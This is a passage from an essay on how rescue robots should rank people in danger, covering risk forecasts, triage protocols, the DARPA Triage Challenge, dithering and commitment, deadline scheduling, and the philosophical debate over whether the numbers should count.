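This repair already brings in outcomes, because the robot has to predict what would happen if it went to each person. Suppose Cem's baseline risk is 1.0 and his chance of rescue rises from 10% to 30%. With the minimum at 20%, the robot switches from Ben to Cem, even though it ranks people by baseline risk, which hasn't changed. The switch is a mistake if the aim is to prevent falls, because Cem's rescue benefit is 0.30 and Ben's is 0.72. The minimum excludes people whom the robot has little chance of saving, but it doesn't account for differences in that chance among everyone else.

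Medical guidance often considers a patient's need together with the likely outcome of treatment. The American Medical Association's *Allocating limited health care resources* (2022), part of its code of ethics, gives first priority to patients for whom treatment will avoid premature death or an extremely poor outcome. Under this wording, a patient close to death gets first priority only if treatment would make a difference, and going to Cem probably wouldn't.

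Disaster triage protocols explicitly exclude some of the casualties most likely to die from immediate treatment. Under START, a protocol common in the United States, a responder who finds a casualty not breathing opens the airway. If breathing doesn't start, the responder tags the person black and moves on. SALT, a later American protocol, has a category called "expectant" for casualties who are still alive but unlikely to survive with the resources available. On a quiet night, a hospital team might do everything it could to save the same patient. The patient's baseline risk is equally high in both situations, but after a disaster the time spent on one patient could instead save several others.

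The "expectant" label doesn't have to be final, since responders can return to patients given it when more help arrives. A robot could likewise keep Cem on a second list. If he caught hold of a pipe at the edge of the trench, his chance of rescue would go up, and the robot would move him back to the main list.

Planners have proposed similar exclusions for epidemics. *Decision Model for Allocation of Intensive Care Unit Beds* describes a protocol that Christian and colleagues designed for an influenza pandemic. The protocol uses the SOFA score, which measures how badly a patient's organs are failing. To qualify for a bed, patients have to meet the inclusion criteria, meet none of the exclusion criteria and satisfy a minimum standard for survival. Severe illness can help a patient qualify, but among those who do, the highest priority goes to the patients most likely to survive.

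### When the forecast is wrong

Ranking people by baseline risk requires forecasting what each of them will do, and the 2014 robot used a very simple straight-line forecast. Vanderelst and Winfield (2017), in *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, say that the model of the human is potentially the most challenging part of such a system, but that it needs to be only as complex as the robot and its job require. For a robot guarding a trench, it might be enough if the robot also took into account whether people are looking where they are going.

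Even so, small errors can change whom the robot helps first. Suppose Hana is reading her phone and walking at 1 m per second. The centre of an open manhole, 60 cm across, is 5 m away, and the robot's tracking system shows her heading straight for it. The robot puts her baseline risk at 1. Ivo is walking towards another manhole but glances up now and then, so his baseline risk is 0.6, and the robot goes to Hana.

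Now suppose the tracking system has her heading wrong by 5 degrees. Treating her as a point, the distance by which her path misses the centre is

5 m × sin 5° ≈ 0.44 m

The manhole's radius is 0.30 m, so she passes about 14 cm clear of the rim. Her true baseline risk is 0, so Ivo should have come first. Any error above about 3.4 degrees would have had the same effect.

The robot can reduce the problem by measuring again every half second, as Winfield and colleagues' robot did. When Hana is about a metre from the manhole, a 5-degree error shifts her predicted path by only about 9 cm, so the robot can predict that she will miss it. But she takes four seconds to get that close, and Ivo may have fallen by then.

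The robot could do better by treating her heading as uncertain. If the tracking errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 degrees, and the robot has no other information about where she is going, there is about a 51% chance that she is on course for the manhole. Her baseline risk is then 0.51, so the robot goes to Ivo. A yes-or-no forecast would treat that 51% chance as a certainty. Such errors matter more when the robot ranks people, since the person at the top of a long list is often there partly because the robot overestimated her risk.

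The false alarm deprives Ivo of his chance of help. If the robot would have stopped him nine times out of ten, it gives up a rescue benefit of 0.54 and gains nothing. Hana may also be harmed if the robot blocks her way and she walks into it. In the 2014 paper, a low-speed collision has a danger score of 4 and a fall has a score of 10. Leaving someone alone therefore has an expected score of 10 times her baseline risk, and a certain collision is better only if that risk is above 0.4. Hana's risk is 0.51, so if nobody else is in danger, the robot should get in her way, though it would bump into her needlessly almost half the time. Shouting a warning would harm her much less, and a robot that could do so would be justified in acting at a far lower risk.

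### What rescue robots can now assess

The Triage Challenge, run by DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, is the most recent large test of robots' ability to tell who is in greatest danger. It offered prizes for machines that help medics sort casualties, and it ended with a final in Texas in November 2026. The casualties in these exercises were already injured, so the danger was that they would die without treatment.

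DARPA's *Three Years, Three Events* gives the scores for the 2025 round, in which teams gained points for correctly identifying injuries and lost points for wrong reports. DART, a team from the research organisation Battelle, came first with 728, ahead of the University of Maryland's RoboScout with 630. Rankings varied considerably with the conditions. DART scored highest in an attack scenario involving a C-130 transport plane, but three other teams beat it in a night ambush.

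DARPA's *Demonstrating the Full Potential of Rapid, Life-saving Triage* describes the two parts of the 2026 final. The first had separate tests of finding casualties, judging within five minutes who was severely injured, assessing injuries in detail and measuring vital signs. False alarms lowered the score in the test of finding people. In the second part, robots and medics worked together, and 20% of the score depended on how many severely injured casualties the medics treated before they "died". Half depended on how quickly and accurately the machines located and classified people, and the rest on decisions about evacuation.

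RoboScout, which used drones and three four-legged robots, won the $1.5 million grand prize for saving the most lives in the joint exercise. Infobae's *Un equipo universitario ganó USD 1,5 millones con perros robot y drones* (2026) explains how the ground robots took a pulse without touching anyone. A camera on the robot's arm films the forehead and cheeks, where each heartbeat slightly changes the colour of the skin, and software measures how often the colour changes. A 3D camera measures breathing from the movement of the chest. A program that draws on statistics from real trauma cases then estimates how urgently each person needs evacuation.

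With the robots' help, RoboScout's medics found every casualty, while medics working without robots found about half. Searching matters because a ranking can't help people who haven't been found. UA.News' *У США університетська команда виграла $1,5 млн у конкурсі оборонного агентства* reports a result that bears more directly on baseline risk. A university team identified three casualties who had at first seemed stable but were getting worse from internal bleeding. A robot that ranked people by how they looked on arrival would have placed all three too low.

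DART won the separate prizes for finding casualties, rapid triage and trauma assessment, while RoboScout won only the prize for vital signs. So the team whose machines assessed injuries best did not save the most lives.

The final is weaker evidence about real emergencies. The casualties were mostly volunteers with make-up wounds, and a healthy volunteer presumably has a healthy pulse however bad the wound looks. The vital-signs test could therefore show whether a robot had measured a pulse correctly, but not whether that pulse would have predicted a death. Jeremy Pamplin, who ran the programme, said the teams' models still needed checking against data from real trauma patients, according to UA.News. RoboScout's operators also controlled its robots by hand for nearly 40% of each run.

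A parallel contest did use real records from trauma centres. Entrants wrote algorithms to predict which patients would need a life-saving intervention. To win a prize in 2025, according to DARPA's *Tackling Complex Data*, an algorithm had to beat a baseline program and reach set levels of sensitivity (catching enough of the patients who needed help), specificity (avoiding too many false alarms) and lead time (predicting the need early enough to be useful). The leading team scored 25.87 with extensive health records and 25.53 with vital signs alone. The similar scores are encouraging for robots, which won't have a stranger's medical records. But vital signs taken in a hospital usually include blood pressure, which is harder to measure from a distance than pulse or breathing.

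These robots sent their assessments to the medics' tablets, and the medics decided whom to treat first. Derek Paley, who leads RoboScout, told Tucker (2026), in *When a Catastrophe Is Too Big or Dangerous*, that some patients will live only if a medic reaches them within ten minutes, while others will die even if a medic arrives at once. Both groups have a baseline risk of 1, so highest-risk-first ranks them equally, even though only the first group can be saved.

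## Trying to save both

If one patient will die within ten minutes and another can wait an hour, a medic may be able to save both. A designer might therefore give a robot the *save-both aim*, an instruction to prevent harm to everyone in danger, with no order of priority. Asimov's First Law has the same form, since it forbids a robot to let any human come to harm. Science News Explores' *Teaching robots right from wrong* points out that the law would make a robot rescue a friend heading for a hole, but would not help it choose between two people if it could save only one.

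### An aim without an order

A robot told to save both Ana and Ben must still drive towards one of them first, and the instruction doesn't determine which. This doesn't matter if there is time to reach them in either order. But if only one order works, the robot has to find it without help from the instruction.

The instruction also leaves out what counts as second best. Read literally, it makes saving one person as much a failure as saving nobody. Designers would presumably want one rescue to count as better than none, so they have to add a ranking of outcomes.

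### How the robot lost both

The 2014 robot shows what can happen without an order. It began with two equal scores. A tie alone is harmless, because a program that always takes the first of several equal options on its list will drive steadily towards the same proxy. But the A-robot calculated its scores from tracked positions and headings, which are never quite the same twice, so a tiny change can put the left proxy ahead in one round and the right proxy ahead in the next.

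The A-robot also had what Winfield and colleagues call a stateless controller, so it kept no record of which proxy it had just set out to save. Every half second it compared its options from scratch and could turn towards the other proxy. It drove at most 1 m in ten seconds, or 5 cm between decisions. In the failed run described earlier, it missed both proxies 4.8 seconds after detecting that they were in danger. That was enough time for nine or ten decisions and 48 cm of driving, which was useful only if most of it was in the same direction.

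In an invented example, a robot stands midway between two people, 3 m from each. It moves at 1 m per second, and both people will fall in 4 seconds, so it can reach either one with a second to spare. Driving left for half a second and coming back uses up that second. If it makes another detour like this, it can't reach either person in time.

The lack of memory had helped in the trial with one proxy, because fresh measurements kept correcting the robot's forecast. A good remedy would keep updating the forecast and also record the robot's current choice.

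Other robots can fail in the same way. Science News Explores describes a humanoid version of the A-robot that wavers from side to side and usually saves neither, though the article gives no counts. *The Irrational Machine* (Howard, 2025) catalogues similar failures in route-planning robots and calls them neuroses. When a robot rates two routes almost equally, a rounding error or a small change in battery level can reverse their order. If the robot replans constantly, it will keep changing direction.

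This can happen even without noise. In one of Howard's examples, a robot always moves to the neighbouring square with the lowest "fear" value. Square A has a value of 0.1, and its neighbours have values of 0.3, 0.9 and 0.9, so the robot moves from A to the square with 0.3, square B. B's neighbours are A and two squares with values of 0.4, so the robot returns to A. It then moves back and forth between A and B forever.

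Extra caution can make matters worse. Howard describes a robot that pauses to recheck whenever two routes differ in cost by less than 2%. Small sensor updates keep the difference below 2%, so the robot keeps pausing. Howard's examples use small grids, so they show how these failures can arise but not how common they are in working robots.

The A-robot made 22 rescues in 33 runs, an average of 0.67 per run. If one rescue was always possible, as Winfield believed, a robot that always secured one would have made at least 33. Trying to save both without a set order therefore led to at least 11 fewer rescues.

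### Keeping to a choice

The usual remedy is *commitment*: the robot keeps to the person it has chosen unless a much better option appears. Howard recommends short periods in which the robot may not change its plan, and a margin by which a new option must beat the current one. With a margin *m*, a robot on its way to person *i* switches to person *j* only if

rescue benefit of *j* − rescue benefit of *i* > *m*

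The right margin *m* depends on how noisy the estimates are. If each estimate can be wrong by up to 0.03, two people with equal rescue benefits can appear to differ by up to 0.06. A margin of at least 0.06 stops the robot from switching between them because of noise alone.

A robot that commits to one rescue can still save both. The A-robot did so three times by finishing one rescue early enough to start the next, and a robot that always worked this way would probably have saved both more often.

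The margin can make the robot choose worse when conditions really change. Suppose *m* is 0.1 and the robot is driving towards someone whose rescue benefit is 0.50 when another person's rises to 0.58. The robot keeps going, and in a thousand such emergencies it would prevent about 80 fewer falls than if it had switched. A larger margin protects against more noise but makes the robot ignore larger improvements.

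A margin can also keep the robot heading towards someone who no longer needs it. If Ben looks up from his phone and stops, his rescue benefit drops to zero. If somebody else then has a rescue benefit of 0.08, the difference is smaller than the 0.1 margin, and the robot continues towards Ben. So the designers also need a rule that ends the commitment when the chosen person is safe or beyond help.

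Philosophers have studied the same trade-off in human planning. Michael Bratman argued that intentions make plans stable enough to carry out, but that people must be able to revise them when things change. Cariani's *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents* describes how Bratman and two colleagues turned this idea into a design for artificial agents. By default, the agent ignores options that conflict with its current plan, but a "filter override" picks out exceptions for it to consider. This check is only useful if it takes less computing than a full comparison, so it will sometimes pick the wrong options.

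Cariani proposes that an agent should reconsider when a conflicting option is valuable enough in some respect that the agent can check with almost no effort. For a rescue robot, that might be how close someone is to the edge. Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, found filtering useful in a simplified version of Tileworld, a simulated grid where an agent scores points by filling holes. Later experiments confirmed this but showed that the value of filtering depended considerably on the environment.

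Much of this work assumes that computing power is limited, which was hardly the A-robot's problem. It could compare all 30 actions every half second, but it lost driving time whenever it acted on a new result, so it would have needed commitment even with unlimited computing power.

### Buridan's ass

Commitment makes dithering rarer, but no mechanism can guarantee that a robot will always choose in time. *Buridan's Principle* (Lamport, 1984) argues that nothing can be certain to choose between separate options within a fixed time if the choice depends on a continuously varying quantity. The principle is named after the story of Buridan's ass, which starves midway between two bales of hay.

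The argument is short. Put one bale at position 0 and the other at position 1, and let the ass start at *x*. Write *A*ₜ(*x*) for its position after *t* seconds. An ass that starts at a bale stays there, so

*A*ₜ(0) = 0 and *A*ₜ(1) = 1

Lamport assumes that physical systems are continuous, so a small enough change in the starting position makes only a small change in the position at time *t*. A continuous function that goes from 0 to 1 passes through every value in between. Some starting positions must therefore leave the ass between the bales at time *t*, however large *t* is. If we replace the ass with a robot, the bales with two people in danger, and *t* with the last moment for a rescue, some starting positions must leave the robot between the two people at that moment.

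Adding a default, such as going left when undecided, does not solve the problem, because the robot then has to determine whether it is undecided, and that too depends on a continuous quantity. Noise does not guarantee a decision either. Vibrations can knock a ball off a knife edge, but Lamport answers that if the ball lands at random, they are as likely to keep it on the edge as to knock it off. Noise makes it impossible to starve the ass on purpose, but the ass could still starve by accident. *On the Glitch Phenomenon* (Lamport and Palais, 2017) gives the principle a general mathematical form, showing that any device that makes such a choice and behaves continuously will take arbitrarily long for some inputs.

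In practice, these inputs can be extremely rare. Lamport reports that the chance that a well-designed circuit is still undecided falls exponentially with time. If it halved every microsecond, it would be less than one in a million after 20 microseconds. Computer designers therefore allow a little extra time to make this kind of failure much less likely than others.

The principle doesn't explain the 14 runs in which the A-robot saved nobody. Its computer picked an action every half second, but then picked a different one. Lamport explains that a computer can normally test stored values within a fixed time, because each stored bit is clearly either 0 or 1. A program can therefore compare two stored scores and take the left-hand option if they are equal. The difficulty arises when the computer reads an outside signal while it is changing. The robot as a whole is still a physical system, so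 a tiny risk of indecision remains, though it is probably smaller than the risk of a flat battery.

Extra time also matters on a larger scale. Lamport imagines a driver heading for a tree in the middle of the road. If she stops first, she can hesitate over which way to go round without hitting it. A rescue robot usually can't gain time by stopping, because the people in danger keep moving.

### Deadlines and routes

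Besides keeping to a plan, the robot has to find a good one. It could save both Dora and Emil, but only if it went to Emil first. Finding such an order is a scheduling problem. Each person has a deadline, the latest time at which the robot can arrive and still help, and the robot tries to meet as many deadlines as possible.

Suppose N is 4 seconds away and has a deadline of 13 seconds, while F is 7 seconds away and has a deadline of 8 seconds. The trip between them takes 5 seconds, and each rescue is instantaneous.

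| Order | Arrival at N (deadline 13 s) | Arrival at F (deadline 8 s) | People saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest first: N, F | 4 s | 9 s | 1 |
| Earliest deadline first: F, N | 12 s | 7 s | 2 |

Nearest-first loses F by one second. Going to the person with the earliest deadline saves both, since N can wait.

Earliest-deadline-first fails when the most urgent rescue takes the robot too far from everyone else. Suppose X is 5 seconds away with a deadline of 5 seconds, and Y is 4 seconds away in another direction with a deadline of 8. Z is 2 seconds beyond Y and has a deadline of 9. X is 6 seconds from both Y and Z.

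| Order | Arrival at X (deadline 5 s) | Arrival at Y (deadline 8 s) | Arrival at Z (deadline 9 s) | People saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest deadline first: X, Y, Z | 5 s | 11 s | 13 s | 1 |
| Abandon X: Y, Z, X | 12 s | 4 s | 6 s | 2 |

No order saves all three, because the robot can save X only by going there first, and then it is too late for the others. Nearest-first happens to give the better order here, although it failed with N and F.

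Scheduling theory has an exact solution for a simpler problem, in which one machine must finish as many jobs as possible on time. J. M. Moore published it in 1968, in *An n Job, One Machine Sequencing Algorithm*, and credited the version now in use to T. E. Hodgson. The Moore-Hodgson algorithm sorts the jobs by deadline and adds up their durations until it finds one that would finish late. It then removes the longest job up to and including that one, and repeats the check on the shortened list. When every job left on the list would finish on time, the machine does them in order, then does the rejected ones.

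*A simple proof of the Moore-Hodgson Algorithm* (2021) works through Moore's own example of eight jobs.

| Job | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 6 | 8 | 9 | 11 | 20 | 25 | 28 | 35 |
| Duration | 4 | 1 | 6 | 3 | 6 | 8 | 7 | 10 |

The first three jobs would finish at times 4, 5 and 11. Job 3 would miss its deadline of 9, and the algorithm removes it because it is the longest of the three. Jobs 4, 5 and 6 then finish on time, but job 7 would finish at 29, one unit late. The algorithm therefore removes job 6, the longest job on the list so far. Job 7 now finishes at 21 and job 8 at 31, so six of the eight jobs are on time, and no other schedule does better.

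The jobs up to and including the first late one can't all finish on time, whatever their order. The one that comes last can't finish before the sum of their durations, which is later than every deadline in the group. Removing the longest job frees the most time for the others. If an optimal schedule kept the longest job and dropped a shorter one from the group, we could swap the two without making any other job late.

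The method would suit an operator who has to guide several people out of danger by radio, one at a time, if each call takes a fixed time. Some calls might matter more than others, for instance if three people were listening instead of one. *A simple proof of the Moore-Hodgson Algorithm* extends the guarantee to jobs of unequal importance, but only if no job is more important than a shorter one.

A robot that has to travel cannot rely on the method, because the time each rescue takes depends on where the robot was before. In the example with X, Y and Z, the trips in order of deadline take 5, 6 and 2 seconds. If we treat these as fixed durations, the robot would reach Y too late, so the algorithm removes Y, which has the longest trip so far. The robot would then reach Z after 7 seconds, before the deadline of 9. But the trip to Z takes 2 seconds only from Y. From X it takes 6, so the robot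 arrives after 11 seconds and saves one person instead of the planned two.

The problem with travel, which computer scientists call the deadline travelling salesman problem, is much harder. Even finding a route that reaches everyone in time is NP-complete, according to *Optimal k-Coverage Charging Problem* (2019), so nobody knows a method that solves every large case quickly. Ren and Salavatipour (2024), in *Approximation Schemes for Orienteering and Deadline TSP in Doubling Metrics*, report that the best known fast method for the general problem guarantees a result only within some factor of the best possible, and that factor grows with the logarithm of the number of places. For whole-number distances in a class of spaces that includes an ordinary flat floor, they found a method that can get as close to the best route as desired, although the computing time rises steeply with the accuracy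 required.

These results matter only when a robot has many people to reach. It can visit three people in 6 possible orders and five people in 120, so it could add up the travel times for every order and choose the best. With ten people there are about 3.6 million orders, and an approximate method becomes attractive. In a small emergency, the robot is more likely to fail because its deadlines are wrong than because it can't compute the best route.

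### One for certain or a chance of both

A robot that is unsure of its deadlines may have to gamble. At first, it can perhaps try to save both people and still be sure of saving one. After some point, trying for both puts that certain rescue at risk. Suppose the robot can now either save one person for certain or take a route that saves both with probability *p* and otherwise saves neither.

The expected number of rescues is 1 for the certain option and 2*p* for the gamble, so a robot that aims to maximize this number would gamble when *p* is above 0.5. Other aims can lead to different choices.

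| Aim | *p* = 0.4 | *p* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Most expected rescues | Secure one (1 against 0.8) | Gamble (1.2 against 1) |
| Best chance of saving everyone | Gamble (0.4 against 0) | Gamble (0.6 against 0) |
| Least chance of saving nobody | Secure one (0 against 0.6) | Secure one (0 against 0.4) |

Taken literally, the aim of saving both means maximizing the chance of saving everyone. A robot with this aim would gamble even if *p* were 0.01, giving up a certain rescue of one person for a 1% chance of saving two. The 2014 robot saved both proxies in three of 33 runs, so by this standard it did better than a robot that always saves exactly one, though few people would choose it for that reason.

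Always avoiding the risk of total failure is also hard to defend. With *p* at 0.99, the robot would still refuse the gamble and let one person die to remove a 1% risk of losing both. Over a thousand such emergencies, it would save 1,000 people instead of about 1,980.

Counting expected rescues avoids both extremes, but it assumes that losing two people is exactly twice as bad as losing one. Somebody might think it worse than that, for example if the two are a child's only parents. Let losing both be *k* times as bad as losing one. The certain option then has a badness of 1, and the gamble has an expected badness of (1 − *p*) × *k*, so the gamble is better only if

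*p* > 1 − 1/*k*

If *k* is 2, the threshold is the familiar 0.5. If *k* is 3, the threshold is about 0.67, and the robot should turn down the gamble at 0.6.

The two people may also see the gamble differently. If the robot would otherwise be certain to save the nearer one, a gamble with a 0.6 chance of saving both lowers her chance of survival from 1 to 0.6 and raises the other person's from 0 to 0.6. If a coin toss would otherwise decide whom the robot saves, each has a 0.5 chance, so the gamble improves both people's chances. It still leaves both dead in 40% of cases.

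### Warning everyone at once

A robot may have to choose between two people only because it has too few possible actions. All 30 of the A-robot's candidate actions were drives to different points on the floor, so its consequence engine could not test a shout, which might have helped both proxies. Science News Explores reports that one of Winfield's colleagues was working on a robot that could call out or raise an arm. The other robot would then stop or give the equivalent of "It's OK. I know what I'm doing." That answer would also improve the rescuing robot's forecast, since someone who knows about the hole has a much lower baseline risk.

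Suppose two people will fall without help, and a shout has a 0.6 chance of stopping each one. The expected number of rescues is 1.2, the same as for the gamble with *p* at 0.6. If the two people react independently, the chance of saving nobody is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, and the chance of saving both is 0.36. If they either both hear the shout or both miss it, as they might when a lorry is passing, the shout is the same gamble as before.

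The robot can shout while driving to someone it is certain to save. This gives a higher expected number of rescues than shouting alone, 1.6, and removes any chance of saving nobody. Driving without shouting would save exactly one person, and the shout adds a 0.6 chance of saving the other as well. A warning can also give the robot more time, as stopping does for Lamport's driver. If Emil pauses for three seconds to see who is shouting, the robot can reach Dora first and still get to him.

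A warning may startle someone at the edge, and people will learn to ignore a robot that shouts too often. But designers should look for actions that help several people before they write a rule for choosing between them. Closing a gate or switching on a light might work as well as a shout.

### Saving one when both would cost no more

The robots discussed so far save one person because they can't be sure of saving both. The philosopher Joe Horton (2017) asked about a rescuer who could save both without sacrificing more but is willing to save only one. In his example, two children are about to die, and you can either do nothing or give up your arms to save one or both of them.

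Doing nothing seems permissible because a rescue requires such a large sacrifice, but saving only one child seems wrong because you could save both with no greater sacrifice. If both judgments are right, it seems to follow that you ought to save neither child if you aren't going to save both. That is hard to believe, since a child you were willing to save would die. Horton named this the All or Nothing Problem.

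His solution is that your willingness to make the sacrifice removes your excuse. If you are willing to lose your arms for one child, you ought to save both, and if you won't do that, you should do the next best thing and save one. Pummer (2019) raises two objections in *All or Nothing, but If Not All, Next Best or Nothing*. Everyone who makes a sacrifice for others was willing to make it, so on Horton's view nobody who does so goes beyond their duty. The solution also seems to favour the selfish, because someone who was willing to lose her arms but kept them did wrong, while someone who was never willing did not.

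Pummer instead rejects the step from the two plausible claims to the conclusion, which assumes that we should always prefer a permissible act to a wrong one. He imagines that you can save a hundred children by dying painfully in a pit of hot coals. You could instead die in the same way and save both the hundred and another child's foot. You are allowed to stay out of the pit, and it would be wrong to jump in and needlessly let the child lose a foot. But it would be absurd to say that if you aren't going to save the foot, you must let the hundred children die. Pummer concludes that saving only some can be wrong when you could save everyone by making the same sacrifice, but still conditionally permissible, meaning permissible given that you aren't going to save everyone.

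Gordon-Solmon (2020) explains why the rescuer may refuse at first but has to save both once she goes in. Only her interest in keeping her arms entitles her to refuse. If she gives them up, she has no excuse left for leaving the second child.

A robot has no comparable interest of its own, so the problem doesn't arise in the same way. Pummer adds that if saving the children required no sacrifice from you, you plausibly ought to save both, and if you don't save both, you ought to save one. For a robot, this gives a clear ranking: both, then one, then neither.

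Designers could still recreate the problem by writing two separate rules. Suppose one rule allows a robot to stay out of a fire that would destroy it, and the other forbids it, if it goes in, to leave behind anyone it could have brought out. An operator who dislikes one of two trapped people orders the robot to fetch only the other. If the robot cannot override the order, it can comply with both rules only by staying outside, and both people die. Under Pummer's ranking, a robot that wasn't going to save both would still go in and save one.

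## Choosing the largest expected benefit

A robot that ranks saving both people above saving one still has to act before it knows which of these it will manage. The expected-benefit rule deals with this by comparing changes in risk. For each action *a* that the robot could take, it adds up how far that action lowers everyone's risk:

total benefit of *a* = sum over all people *i* of (*b*ᵢ − *r*ᵢ(*a*))

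Here *b*ᵢ is person *i*'s baseline risk, and *r*ᵢ(*a*) is their remaining risk if the robot does *a*. The robot takes the action with the largest total reduction in risk. A shout that lowers three people's risk by 0.3 each has a total of 0.9, so the robot would choose it over driving to Ben, which lowers one person's risk by 0.72. If an action would put somebody in more danger, for instance by startling them at an edge, their term is negative.

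When the robot drives to one person and this makes no difference to the others, the total reduces to that person's rescue benefit.

### One rescue after another

For a series of rescues, *a* stands for the whole series, because each person's chance of being rescued successfully depends on when the robot arrives. Suppose the robot in the yard has time for a second trip. Ana's chance falls from 0.95 to 0.6 if she comes second, and Ben's falls from 0.8 to 0.3 if he does.

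| Order | First rescue | Second rescue | Total benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben, then Ana | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 | 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 | 0.90 |
| Ana, then Ben | 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.285 | 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 | 0.555 |

Starting with Ben would prevent about 345 more falls per thousand emergencies. He should come first because waiting would reduce his benefit by 0.45, but Ana's by only 0.105.

The robot has to compare complete rescue orders to find the largest total benefit, because the person with the larger benefit may lose less by waiting. Suppose P has a benefit of 0.7 if the robot reaches P first and 0.6 if it reaches P second, while Q has 0.6 and 0.1. Going to P first gives a total of 0.8, and going to Q first gives 1.2. A robot that chose the largest single benefit at each step would go to P first and lose most of Q's benefit.

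Nearest-first roughly follows *s*, the chance of success, and highest-risk-first follows *b*, so each rule reflects only one factor in the product *b* × *s*. Ana has the highest *s* in the yard and Cem the highest *b*. Ben is second on both factors, so neither rule would pick him, even though his product is the largest.

### Whether the numbers should count

The formula adds up benefits to different people, which some philosophers think is a mistake. In the earlier case, the robot can save either one person to the west or three to the east. Going west has a total benefit of 1 and going east has a total of 3, so a robot following the expected-benefit rule goes east.

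John Taurek denied that the difference in numbers gives a stranger any reason to prefer the larger group. His 1977 article *Should the Numbers Count?* describes a case with a limited supply of a life-saving drug. In Lawlor's retelling in *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities*, a man called David needs all of the drug to survive, while five other people need only a fifth each.

Taurek's first premise is that you may give the drug to David if you know and like him. The blog post *Yeah, the numbers should count* explains that it would be strange if a real obligation to save five people gave way to such a slight preference. Taurek infers that there was no obligation. He also argues that if David owned the drug, he could keep it without wronging the five, and that someone else may do for David whatever he may do for himself.

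Taurek also argues that if the five die, each of them loses one life, just as David would. Nobody suffers five deaths, so the outcome is not five times as bad for anyone. He thinks we go wrong when we add people's losses together as we might add up the value of damaged goods.

If the numbers give no reason to save one group over the other, Taurek would toss a coin, which gives all six people a 50% chance. According to *A New Taurek Problem*, he would do the same with one life against five hundred, and Sanders applies the argument to one person against ten billion. Bradley (2009), in *Saving People and Flipping Coins*, interprets Taurek as saying that only a coin toss treats everyone with the right degree of respect. Taurek himself writes only that he is inclined to give equal chances, which leaves room for others to choose differently.

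A year later, in *Innumerate Ethics*, Derek Parfit objected that we can infer little about what a bystander should do from your permission to favour yourself. Many people think you may refuse to give up an arm to save a stranger's life. But a bystander who could save either your arm or the stranger's life ought to save the life. Parfit also denied that counting people ignores them as individuals. He argued that if we give equal weight to saving each person, we have more reason to save several than to save one.

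Parfit's first objection is especially strong for a robot, which has no friends among the six and is not keeping its own medicine. Its designers can't appeal to either permission, so they would have to rely on the premise that different people's losses can't be added together.

That premise creates its own problem. *Don't Count on Taurek* argues that ignoring the numbers produces inconsistent choices. Suppose saving David is as good as saving all five, and also as good as saving just one of the five. Then saving one of the five should be as good as saving all of them. But if the robot could save all five and left four to die, it would plainly have done worse. Course notes from Pomona College suggest Taurek might answer that if you can't add people's value together, you shouldn't expect the arithmetic to work. He could say that neither saving David nor saving the five is better, without saying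 that they are equal. This avoids the contradiction but leaves a designer without a single ranking of outcomes to program.

### Breaking the tie

Kamm and T. M. Scanlon tried to justify saving the larger group without adding up losses or claiming that two deaths are twice as bad as one. Their argument starts with one person on each side, whose claims balance, so tossing a coin would be fair. If a second person is added on the east side and the robot still tosses a coin, he can complain that it is acting just as it would have if he weren't there. To give his life the same importance as the others', the robot has to let his claim break the tie, so it goes east.

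Michael Otsuka objected that this still relies on adding claims together. The newcomer's claim on its own only equals the claim of the person in the west. It breaks the tie only if we combine it with the claim of the person beside the newcomer, which Taurek argued we shouldn't do.

Jens Timmermann's *The Individualist Lottery* (2004) proposes another way to meet the newcomer's complaint, which is to draw one name at random from everyone in danger. The rescuer saves that person and anyone else who can be saved along with them. With one person in the west and three in the east, each name has a one in four chance of being drawn. Drawing any of the three eastern names sends the robot east to save all three, so it has a three in four chance of going there. Each extra person in the east would raise that chance, so nobody's presence is ignored.

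| Policy | Chance for the person in the west | Chance for each person in the east | Expected rescues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save the larger group | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Toss a coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Draw one name | 0.25 | 0.75 | 2.5 |

Timmermann's lottery gives the person in the west some chance of rescue and saves more people on average than a coin toss. But in a quarter of such emergencies, the robot would still let three people fall to save one. Lawlor thinks we can accept that numbers matter without concluding that we should always save the greater number, and this lottery is one way to act on that view.

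But the case for saving the larger group is stronger when we consider the choice before the emergency. Suppose three of four workers will be trapped together and the fourth alone, and each is equally likely to be the one alone. If the robot always saves the larger group, each worker has a 75% chance of rescue. Flipping a coin between the groups would give each a 50% chance, and drawing one worker's name and saving that worker's group would give each 62.5%. All four therefore have reason to prefer the first policy, and that reason doesn't depend on adding one person's loss to another's. Taurek accepted something like this for a coastguard that evacuates an island, since the people who share the service might have agreed in advance to a policy that improved everyone's chances.

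This seems to me the most promising defence for a rescue robot, because its designers do choose the policy beforehand. It fails for anyone who knows they will usually be alone, such as a night watchman who patrols the far end of a site. He has the same complaint as the workers who are always far from the robot's parking place.

### When one person is harder to save

When each option saves one person, a robot cannot choose by counting lives. In the 2004 film *I, Robot*, two cars sink into a river, and a passing robot has time to rescue one person. It estimates that Del Spooner, a police detective, has a 45% chance of survival and a 12-year-old girl has an 11% chance, so it saves Spooner and leaves the girl to drown. Spooner had shouted at it to save her, and he distrusts robots from then on. *Innocence over utilitarianism*, a study of rescue robots by Sundvall, Drosinou and colleagues (2023),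 opens with this scene.

Spooner and the girl will both certainly drown without help, so their baseline risks are 1 and their rescue benefits are 0.45 and 0.11, respectively. The robot followed the expected-benefit rule by saving Spooner. In a thousand such accidents, it would save about 450 people by always choosing the person in Spooner's position and about 110 by always choosing the person in the girl's.

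In Taurek's drug case, people with an equal chance of being chosen also have an equal chance of surviving. That isn't true in the river case, so a designer who wants to treat the two people equally has to decide whether to equalise their chances of being chosen or their chances of surviving.

| Policy | Spooner's chance of surviving | The girl's chance of surviving | Expected rescues |
|---|---|---|---|
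| Always choose the better chance | 0.45 | 0 | 0.45 |
| Toss a coin | 0.225 | 0.055 | 0.28 |
| Draw lots in proportion to the chances of success | 0.362 | 0.022 | 0.383 |
| Draw lots so that both are equally likely to survive | 0.088 | 0.088 | 0.177 |

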